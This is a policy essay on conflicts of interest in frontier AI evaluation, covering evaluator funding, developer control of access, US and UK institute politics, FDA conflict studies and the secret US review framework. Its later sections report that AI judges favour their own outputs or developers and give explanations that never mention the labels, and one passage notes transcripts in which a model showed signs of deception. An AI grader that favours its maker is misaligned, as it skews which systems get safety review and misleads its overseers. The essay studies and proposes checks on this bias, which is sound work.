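*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, identified every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matched each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. Outsiders ran the remaining evaluations, about 166 in total, or slightly more than two per system card.

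There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in several developers' system cards. Some receive funding from developers they help evaluate, though the study's abstract doesn't give the number. Most of their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and it is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

The abstract doesn't specify how the researchers measured concentration or defined chance allocation. A common test is to keep the numbers of evaluators and grants fixed, have a computer pair evaluators with funders at random thousands of times, and count how often the random pairings are as concentrated as the real ones. Suppose there are twelve funders and twelve evaluators, each evaluator with one main funder. If the pairings were random, at least one funder would support five or more evaluators only about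 2 percent of the time, so a researcher who found that pattern could fairly conclude that chance hadn't produced it.

Concentrated funding could have an innocent explanation, because few foundations care about AI safety, and those that do will naturally support several of the few groups that work on it. A concentration test can't distinguish this from an attempt to control the field. Concentration matters either way, because evaluators that share a funder may share its blind spots, and a second opinion from one of them adds less than it seems to.

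The study doesn't measure bias. To show that developer-funded evaluators are more lenient, it would have to compare their findings with those of other evaluators on the same or similar models. It also relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, as its abstract acknowledges, so it misses undisclosed funding. It can't include models without a system card, such as GPT-4.1. Because evaluations vary greatly in length, the 68 percent may not match the share of effort or of deep reviews.

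### Past jobs and hoped-for jobs

People who can test advanced models have often worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one. Barnes wrote that METR struggles to recruit partly because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. A reviewer who hopes to join a company next year may hesitate to call its model dangerous or agree too readily that a lighter review will do. A former employee may trust old colleagues' account of a model and rate its risk lower than a stranger would.

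Conflicts of interest can also make reviewers too strict. Developers hire people who are good at finding flaws, so an ambitious reviewer might try to impress a future employer with a severe report. Someone who left a company on bad terms might push for a deeper review than its model needs. But former employees also know where developers tend to cut corners, which is valuable when the review lasts only a week.

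A reviewer's hope of a future job is harder to detect than shares or fees. Reviewers can list past employers on a form, but they may not have admitted to anyone that they would welcome a job offer.

### Dependence on the developer for access

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer may still need the developer's permission to do its work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access, along with tokens to run their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that evaluators who depend on developers for access face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lead a developer to deny them access in the future.

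Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources had at most partial independence. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

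Government institutes are divided in a similar way. An international network of them has published three joint tests, and in each one the same institutes led the test and ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. A government institute can therefore be independent of every developer and still depend on another country's institute.

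Because developers control access to their systems, they can also affect the earlier steps of an allocation. As in the ranking example, a developer can push its system down the list by refusing access or granting it late.

Developers can also influence what the public learns. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined non-public evidence. According to METR's account, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR then gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. But a reader of the public report can't tell whether a company withheld something for those reasons or because it was embarrassing.

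A developer may want alarming findings, since they can make its model look powerful. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results about their models' abilities to their own advantage, both by choosing who gets access and by choosing which findings to feature in system cards. A company might therefore welcome a deep review of its flagship model's hacking skills but resist a review of its weak safeguards, and the evaluator would learn which kind of work gets it invited back.

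### The US centre's reporting line

Government testers answer to politicians, though they don't need fees from developers. The American centre, now called CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), doesn't identify the office.

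The centre was already in a weak position. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. If the White House request was as recent as the former officials suggested, it probably doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing them.

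Critics fear that the executive branch is politicising decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

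Others told the agency that a closer connection to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because the centre's budget has stayed flat while its work has grown. Elected leaders also normally direct government bodies, and someone has to coordinate the centre's work with that of the intelligence services. The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

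An informal reporting line could affect which model the centre tests first, how long it spends and whether it publishes the result. Because the line is informal, a request to test one company's model before another's might leave no written record. The Associated Press story doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding or moved a model up or down the list. But now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

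### American testers before British ones

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

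A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said its institute continued to work closely with the United States and both companies.

The UK institute already lacked access to at least one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee and wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. It declined to comment on Politico's story. Anthropic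 therefore appears to have complied with the request, but nobody has shown that the institute would have got the model without it.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded in October 2026 that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. He was confident that talks with the United States would allow it to test the latest models, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

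Google makes Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan's announcement didn't name all the models under evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. It also isn't clear whether Google had received a similar request, or whether American testers had already finished testing its model.

The request mainly affects timing. The June executive order lets the US government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. If a British review of 20 business days could start only afterwards, the two would take about 58 days, compared with 30 if they ran side by side. A developer in a hurry to launch would probably shorten or drop the second review, so a rule about the order of reviews could also reduce their depth.

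There is a reasonable security case for the request. A model that can find weaknesses in government networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. The United States may also want to repair its own systems first. But the rule as the official described it depends on the developer's nationality, and it delays a capable public evaluator regardless of the model's risk. Developers have little freedom to object, because a company that shares a model with the British despite the request risks angering the government that regulates it.

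### How much do financial ties change decisions?

These channels show how a conflict could affect an allocation, but not how often one does or by how much. The best measurements come from the FDA's advisory committees, whose members vote on questions about new drugs after declaring their financial interests. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It estimated how each kind of financial tie related to the odds of voting for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

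| Adviser's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with advisers without ties | p-value | Estimated chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times | 0.03 | 63% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 | No clear difference |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 0.005 | 84% |

The percentages come from The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), which puts the overall chance that a committee member votes for the sponsor at 52 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 52 percent chance means odds of about 1.08. An odds ratio of 4.97 raises those odds to about 5.4, which is a chance of 84 percent, so a vote for the sponsor doesn't become five times as likely. The p-value is the probability of seeing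 a difference at least this large if the tie had no effect, so chance could easily explain the result for advisers with ties on both sides.

FDA advisory committees reported that, on average, half of their meetings included at least one person with a financial conflict of interest, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014). Consulting made up 34 percent of the conflicts and ownership interests 25 percent.

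The results don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company may recruit experts to its advisory board who already like its drug and would have voted for it anyway. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a panel, since such an adviser is likely to favour the sponsor either way. Advisers with ties to several companies showed no detectable bias, which also suggests that counting financial ties is a poor guide to bias. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that a simple tally would exclude some good advisers along with the bad.

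People are also poor judges of their own bias. In one study that The Incidental Economist describes, only 5 percent of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. So a reviewer's sincere assurance of impartiality is weak evidence that the reviewer is impartial.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. According to the Milbank Quarterly, a 2009 study commissioned by the FDA and an earlier, smaller one found no statistically significant link between advisers' ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter says her larger data set revealed relationships that those two studies missed.

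A 2015 paper by James Cooper of George Mason University and a co-author accepted that conflicts of interest might affect individual votes but found that they rarely changed an FDA advisory committee's decision. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, explains that the researchers compared committee decisions with stock market investors' expectations. Committees with conflicts made up most of the sample but produced only 42 percent of the approvals that surprised investors. This result is only partly reassuring, because investors who knew about a conflict would have expected a favourable vote.

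The researchers also compared how often committees recommended drugs with how often the FDA approved them.

| Committees | Recommended by the committee | Approved by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Without conflicts | 69.1% | 71.1% |
| With conflicts in the drug's favour | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| With other conflicts | 67.7% | 73.6% |

The 2015 paper argued that if conflicts of interest had made the advisory committees too lenient, they would have recommended many more drugs than the FDA approved. But the FDA sees a committee's advice before it decides, so its approvals aren't an independent check on that advice. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, cites a study of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 that found the agency's actions mostly matched the committees' votes. Gaffney adds that the 2015 paper didn't compare decisions drug by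 drug or track which drugs later had safety problems.

Both findings can be true, because a committee dilutes one member's bias. Suppose eleven advisers vote independently and ten of them each have a 52 percent chance of supporting a drug. The eleventh adviser decides the outcome only if the other ten split evenly, which happens about 24 percent of the time. Raising the eleventh adviser's chance from 52 to 63 percent makes approval less than 3 percentage points more likely, and raising it to 84 percent adds about 8 points. Real advisers hear the same evidence and tend to agree, so even splits are probably rarer and the effect smaller.

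No published study appears to have measured how much conflicts of interest change which AI systems get deep review. The FDA figures don't measure this either, because FDA advisers vote on finished applications rather than choosing what to examine. But one person or a small team often decides which AI systems get deep review, without ten other votes to dilute a bias. If a conflict made an official who decides alone 11 percentage points more likely to exempt a company's model, that model's chance of avoiding review would rise by the full 11 points.

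## When an AI model helps decide what gets reviewed

An evaluator with more files than it can read may use an AI model to sort them first. If one of the developers under review made that model, this creates a conflict of interest, much like a reviewer owning shares in a company they review.

Low cost is a large part of AI scoring's appeal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that AI scoring in its experiment cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. Developers already use AI to sort some of their own safety material. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested deception or other concerning behaviour. A Claude-based pipeline grouped them, Anthropic discarded the groups that seemed uninteresting, and staff read the most concerning of the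 rest. That pipeline affected which parts of one model's behaviour people looked at, whereas a grader that ranked whole systems would affect which of them got deep review.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A model shows self-preference if it rates its own output higher than equally good output from others. Equal quality matters here, since a strong model may score its own answers highly simply because they are better.

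*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave the best-known early evidence that models favour their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89 percent of the time. The models favoured their own summaries, and this result didn't depend on human ratings, because two models that judge the same pair and each prefer their own summary can't both be right.

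GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. As the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models also came to prefer it more. The researchers suspected that recognition caused the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation didn't prove it.

Another explanation has since gained support. A model that can't answer a question well may also judge answers to it badly, and may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from a different model. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge's own answer received compared with the replacement.

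Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49 percent chance of winning, about 18 percentage points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. The early finding that GPT-4 favored its own summaries therefore did not hold up. This GPT-4 comparison used 59 summaries, and another AI model, GPT-5, decided which ones were inferior.

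Some self-preference remained on multiple-choice questions with known answers, where Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points. Graders can also favour their own work when they use a checklist. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark, while Llama models showed no strong preference. Bias was comparatively low on criteria that were easier to verify, which is a reason to ask a grader narrow factual questions rather than how worrying a system seems.

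### What a label does to a score

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten recent models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. All ten models then scored the 300 sets on a seven-point scale. Without authorship labels, most models gave their own sets higher average scores. The gap fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

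The researchers then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Sets scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

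Names can also influence graders that have no tie to the company. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was grading. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave a model ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The model recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Even an AI grader made by a third company might similarly treat a famous developer differently from an unknown one.

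### Whether models favour their own developer

Developer preference is broader than self-preference, since it covers a company's other products and its reputation. Three sets of experiments tested it by name.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, registered their method in advance and asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They compared how favourably each company's models treated bad news about that company with how favourably they treated bad news about the others. On a scale where 100 percent is total partiality, xAI's models scored 15 percent, DeepSeek's 8, Anthropic's 5 and OpenAI's 4.

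*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to grading. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, chose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file labelled them at random as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, so an unbiased agent would choose each label 25 percent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent.

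*The Quiet Bundling* instead had the same two kinds of agent grade 25 pieces of code under random author labels. It reports roughly 3,600 decisions.

| Task | Favoured its own developer | No clear preference, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss bad news about AI companies | xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, Alibaba |
| Estimate the chance of an AI crash for someone investing in a named company | Anthropic | OpenAI; Google's model leaned slightly against Google |
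| Choose the best of four answers to everyday requests | Claude Code, Codex | |
| Choose the best of four mathematical proofs | Claude Code | Codex |
| Grade labelled computer code | | Claude Code, Codex |

The null results make it hard to claim that AI graders in general favour their makers. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the table can't fairly rank the companies. Anthropic has tested its own models for a related bias by telling them that Claude had written a transcript. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, this changed the scores that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 gave by less than 0.2 points out of ten, but the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

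The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. An agent that grades one piece of code at a time can give equally good pieces the same mark, but one that must choose among four equally good answers has to break the tie, and even a slight preference for a name can decide it.

The software around a model can also affect which model it favours. In another experiment in *The Quiet Bundling*, agents chose which model should act as judge in scenarios that included AI safety reviews. Inside Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Claude 92 percent of the time, even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Without Claude Code's built-in instructions, it did so 7 percent of the time. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models they were a competitor's model switched their preference to that competitor. Evaluators should therefore choose the grader themselves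 and check its instructions for claims about who made it.

### From grading answers to ranking systems

None of these experiments had a model rank AI systems for deep review. The closest is probably *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), in which models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent ones written by people. Hiring, like allocation, means choosing a few candidates from written files. But job applicants want to be selected, while a developer may write its safety file to avoid deep review.

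The direction of the bias is uncertain. A grader biased in favor of its maker might rate the maker's system as safer and spare it a review, or rate it as more capable, and therefore more dangerous, and move it up the list. The second outcome is plausible because both coding agents that Betley and colleagues tested preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models.

The size of the bias is just as uncertain, because a point on a seven-point scale for rating stories doesn't convert into a chance that a system has a serious problem. Still, even a small bias could change which systems get reviewed. In the earlier ranking example, a grader made by flagship system A's developer could have kept A out of review by lowering its estimate of that chance by a sixth, and it could do the same in every round of reviews. An evaluator has to measure the bias on its own files because it can't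 look up the likely bias in a published study.

### A swapped-name check

A team can check a grader for bias by giving it the same file under two developers' names and comparing the scores. Suppose developer X made the grader, which scores each system's need for deep review from 0 to 10. The team reviews any system that scores 6.5 or more. To check the grader, the team runs each of six files ten times under X's name and ten times under the name of a rival, Y. Each run is a new session, so the grader never sees both versions. The averages that follow are invented.

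| File | Under X's name | Under Y's name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | −0.9 |

X's name lowers the score by 0.4 points on average. Files 1 and 6 would get a deep review under Y's name but not under X's, although nothing else in them has changed.

Six files are too few to rule out chance. If the names made no difference, each gap could as easily have had the opposite sign. The five nonzero gaps have 32 possible combinations of signs, and four of those give a total at least as far from zero as the observed −2.4. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this extreme about one time in eight. If six more files repeated the pattern exactly, that probability would fall to about 1 percent.

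The team also needs to know whether the grader gives lower scores only to its own developer's systems, or whether AI models generally score X's systems lower because X has a reputation for being careful. To find out, the team can give the same files to a grader made by Y. Suppose that grader scores them 0.2 points higher under X's name. If the two graders are equally biased towards their own developers, X's reputation changes both graders' scores by −0.1, the average of −0.4 and +0.2, and each grader takes another 0.3 points off its own developer's systems. If both graders had lowered X's score by 0.4, the cause would have been reputation, and replacing one grader with the other wouldn't have helped.

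A third version with no name shows which name is affecting the score. If file 6 scores 7.1 with no name, the grader is too lenient toward X, and if it scores 6.4, the grader is too harsh toward Y.

The swap has to be believable, because a grader may recognise the product names, release dates and test results in a file, and a mismatch could reveal that the file was altered. In Finke and Casper's experiment, some of Claude's answers suggested that the user might be testing whether it would accept fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. Files about unreleased systems, with invented product names, should work better than files about famous ones. The team should also repeat the check whenever it changes the grader, since Anthropic's models differed from one another.

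### Removing names and keeping a person responsible

If the check finds an effect, the simplest remedy is to delete the names before grading. Telling the grader to be fair is less reliable. When Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the columns suitable for an objective assessment, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's didn't. Both became unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers. Finke and Casper also used AI models to score the answers in their study, without telling them which company's model had written each answer, and found no partiality in the scoring.

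Deleting names won't fully hide who the developer is, particularly if developers use their own models to write their files. Collecting the same facts and figures from every developer on a standard form would leave less writing style to recognise. A developer's record may matter to the ranking, for example if the developer has ignored earlier findings, but a person can take that into account after the blind scoring and write down the reason.

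Using graders from several developers helps most against each grader's bias toward its own developer. It does little against a bias from reputation that all the graders share. Disagreements between graders also need interpretation. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes checking Claude graders against OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. Their scores differed most for Meta's Llama 4, and a manual investigation found that the two graders were measuring even-handedness differently, which averaging the scores would have hidden.

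A named person should make the final choice and answer for it, but they can't detect bias by reading the grader's explanations. In 500 runs for each agent, Betley and colleagues found no message to the user that mentioned the labels as a reason for a grade or warned of possible bias. The person also can't correct an omission by reading only the top of the list, so someone has to open a random sample of the files the grader ranked low and judge them without seeing its scores.

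## Publishing the criteria: what it prevents and what it invites

A team can test its own grader by swapping the names in a file, but outsiders can check an allocation only if they know what rule the team meant to follow. Publishing that rule makes it harder for the team to favor a company it likes by bending the rule, but it also lets every developer learn what to change to get a review or avoid one. The size of each effect depends on exactly what the team publishes.

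### Five things an evaluator can publish

| Published | What an outsider can detect | What a developer can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria | A choice made on grounds that aren't on the list | Which facts about its system to play down or play up |
| Their weights | A ranking that doesn't follow from the stated facts | Which fact is the cheapest to change for the effect it has |
| Each system's score | A high-scoring system that got no review, or similar systems with different scores | How close its own system is to the cut-off |
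| The decision, with reasons | Reasons that change from one developer to the next | A rival's release plans, or a review it can advertise |
| The test content | Weak tests, or tests that suit one company's models | The questions themselves |

In the earlier example with four systems and 12 reviewer-weeks, a team that had published only its criteria could review either A and D or B and D, and nobody could object. If it also published its formula and all the figures, anyone could work out that A and D were worth 13.38 and B and D only 11.88, so the team would have to explain choosing B and D.

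The same figures would help A's maker if it saw them before the decision. It could calculate that A drops out of the selection once its reported chance of a serious problem falls below about 0.169, and report 0.165. A maker that knew only the criteria would have to guess how far to lower its estimate, and a larger reduction would be easier to notice. The team can prevent most of this by publishing scores only after it decides. Developers would still learn something for the next round, but their systems would then be compared with different ones.

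A review team's reasons for its choices are useful mainly when outsiders can compare them over time. Suppose the team passes over one company's model because it is open-weight and "available to anyone anyway", and three months later gives another company's open-weight model priority because anyone can download it. Either reason could be sincere, but together they suggest that something other than risk decided at least one of the cases. The team may have to withhold its reasons until the systems are on sale, because a decision about an unreleased model reveals that the model exists. Even then, a public list of released systems that nobody reviewed helps attackers decide where to look for vulnerabilities.

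Test content differs from the other four because publishing it can ruin the test. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to refuse exactly those, and a good score then means very little. Some questions about pathogens or hacking are also dangerous to publish. But an evaluator can keep the questions secret and still publish everything else in the table, as an exam board publishes the syllabus and the marks for each topic but not next year's paper. It can also publish how much effort it put into each test, such as the computing budget and expert days, so that outsiders can check whether it tested each company's model equally hard.

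If even the weights are too sensitive to publish, the evaluator can commit to them without revealing them. Before any developer submits a system, it writes down the full rule and publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector with the right clearance can later confirm that the evaluator applied the original rule and didn't rewrite it partway through to favor someone. The hash doesn't show the public whether the original rule was sensible.

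### The unpublished American framework

The June executive order classifies the benchmark for cyber capability and the threshold for a covered frontier model, but not the voluntary framework. The framework was supposed to explain how developers approach the government, how officials protect the models they receive, and how the two sides choose the trusted partners that get access before the public does.

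An official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The official would not describe its contents, and said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, the White House went through the framework with invited companies. A news report on the AI Now Institute's site lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who would know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to release it to anyone else.

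Even the invited companies could not keep, scan or photograph the document, and they have largely relied on memory since, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month after the meeting, people in the industry still had questions about how to engage the government, who reviews the models and what counts as a covered frontier model. One joked that the definition leaves companies to recognize for themselves when they are making one.

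Some of the contents leaked. Besides the definition and the open-weight exemption, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes high-security storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and a review by various officials instead of a single office. Officials reportedly also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. These details seem unlikely to help a developer cheat on a test or an enemy attack a network. The public has good reason to know that various officials would conduct the review, because that arrangement leaves it unclear who would answer for a decision to examine one company's model and not another's.

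Criticism came from several political directions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

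The coalition's main argument about competition is that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, lead to regulatory capture (in which an industry comes to control the officials who regulate it) and entrench the largest developers' models. Smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the discussions, as *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) also reported. The companies that commented on the draft could influence the rules, and they can plan a launch around a review whose terms they have seen. A company that wasn't briefed may not volunteer because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to, which was one of the industry's own worries after the August meeting.

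Companies with less advanced systems lose little for now by not having read the framework, since the large companies carry the burden of the reviews and many of the others will probably fall outside it. But a small laboratory whose next model might qualify has to decide months ahead whether to leave 30 days for a government review, and whether its customers will expect one. Its larger competitors already know roughly what a review involves.

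### The lawsuit and what it produced

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access to frontier models, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The group argues that without the requested information, the public can't judge whether some companies or countries get special access because of undue influence or favouritism.

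The complaint also describes why a "voluntary" framework matters to companies. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under an export-control law. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide. Trusted partners designated by government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. A company that remembers this has a strong incentive to volunteer and to find out the terms.

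By mid-September, the government had first responded to the lawsuit by handing over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 6 October the framework was still secret, and Democrats were pressing the White House about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

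On 30 October the government refused the narrower request completely. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, which has to describe each withheld record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

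| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged advice |
| Draft of an executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

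The national security exemption covers properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the framework in August as unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of it later. According to the letter, officials also couldn't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. If so, a seven-page document about procedure contains no paragraph the public may safely read, which is possible but a little hard to believe, given what has leaked. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

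The government does not appear to have published the framework since. On 3 December it announced dates under a separate document, the voluntary White House accord on companies' internal controls. The signatories are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and each will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So the administration is willing to make public at least some of what it expects of AI companies.

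### What secrecy protects

There is a real security case for hiding part of the American process. If a developer knows the threshold for a covered frontier model, it can tune a model to score just below it, and a foreign government that knows the benchmark learns which kinds of attack American testers can recognise. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the reviews give the US government early knowledge of what is coming, which it could use for both attack and defence and would want to keep private anyway. The column also suggests that there probably isn't much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

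These arguments support keeping the benchmark secret, and probably the threshold too. They give little reason to hide who decides, how long a decision takes, or whether a company can ask for reasons. If anything, the argument that there isn't much to hide favors publishing, because outside researchers could help improve immature tests, but only if they can see the process.

It is less clear whether the government should name the trusted partners. Hackers could learn from a public list which companies have access to a powerful unreleased model, and one of those companies might have weak security. The government says it withholds the names because it derives them from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers put forward their own customers. But it could publish the criteria without the names. The order gives only a purpose, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the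 cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which a hospital, a bank, a security firm and a friendly contractor could all claim to serve.

In the index, the first message naming approved partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who got early access before they had finished the document meant to govern those decisions. They may have worked from a good draft, or they may have written the framework to fit choices they had already made. Only someone who had seen both the framework and those choices could tell.

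### Britain and the European Union

The British institute comes close to the division recommended above, since it has stated its selection criteria publicly and keeps its methods confidential, but it lacks the fourth item in the table. Ministers generally won't say which models it has tested, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed over a model that met every criterion.

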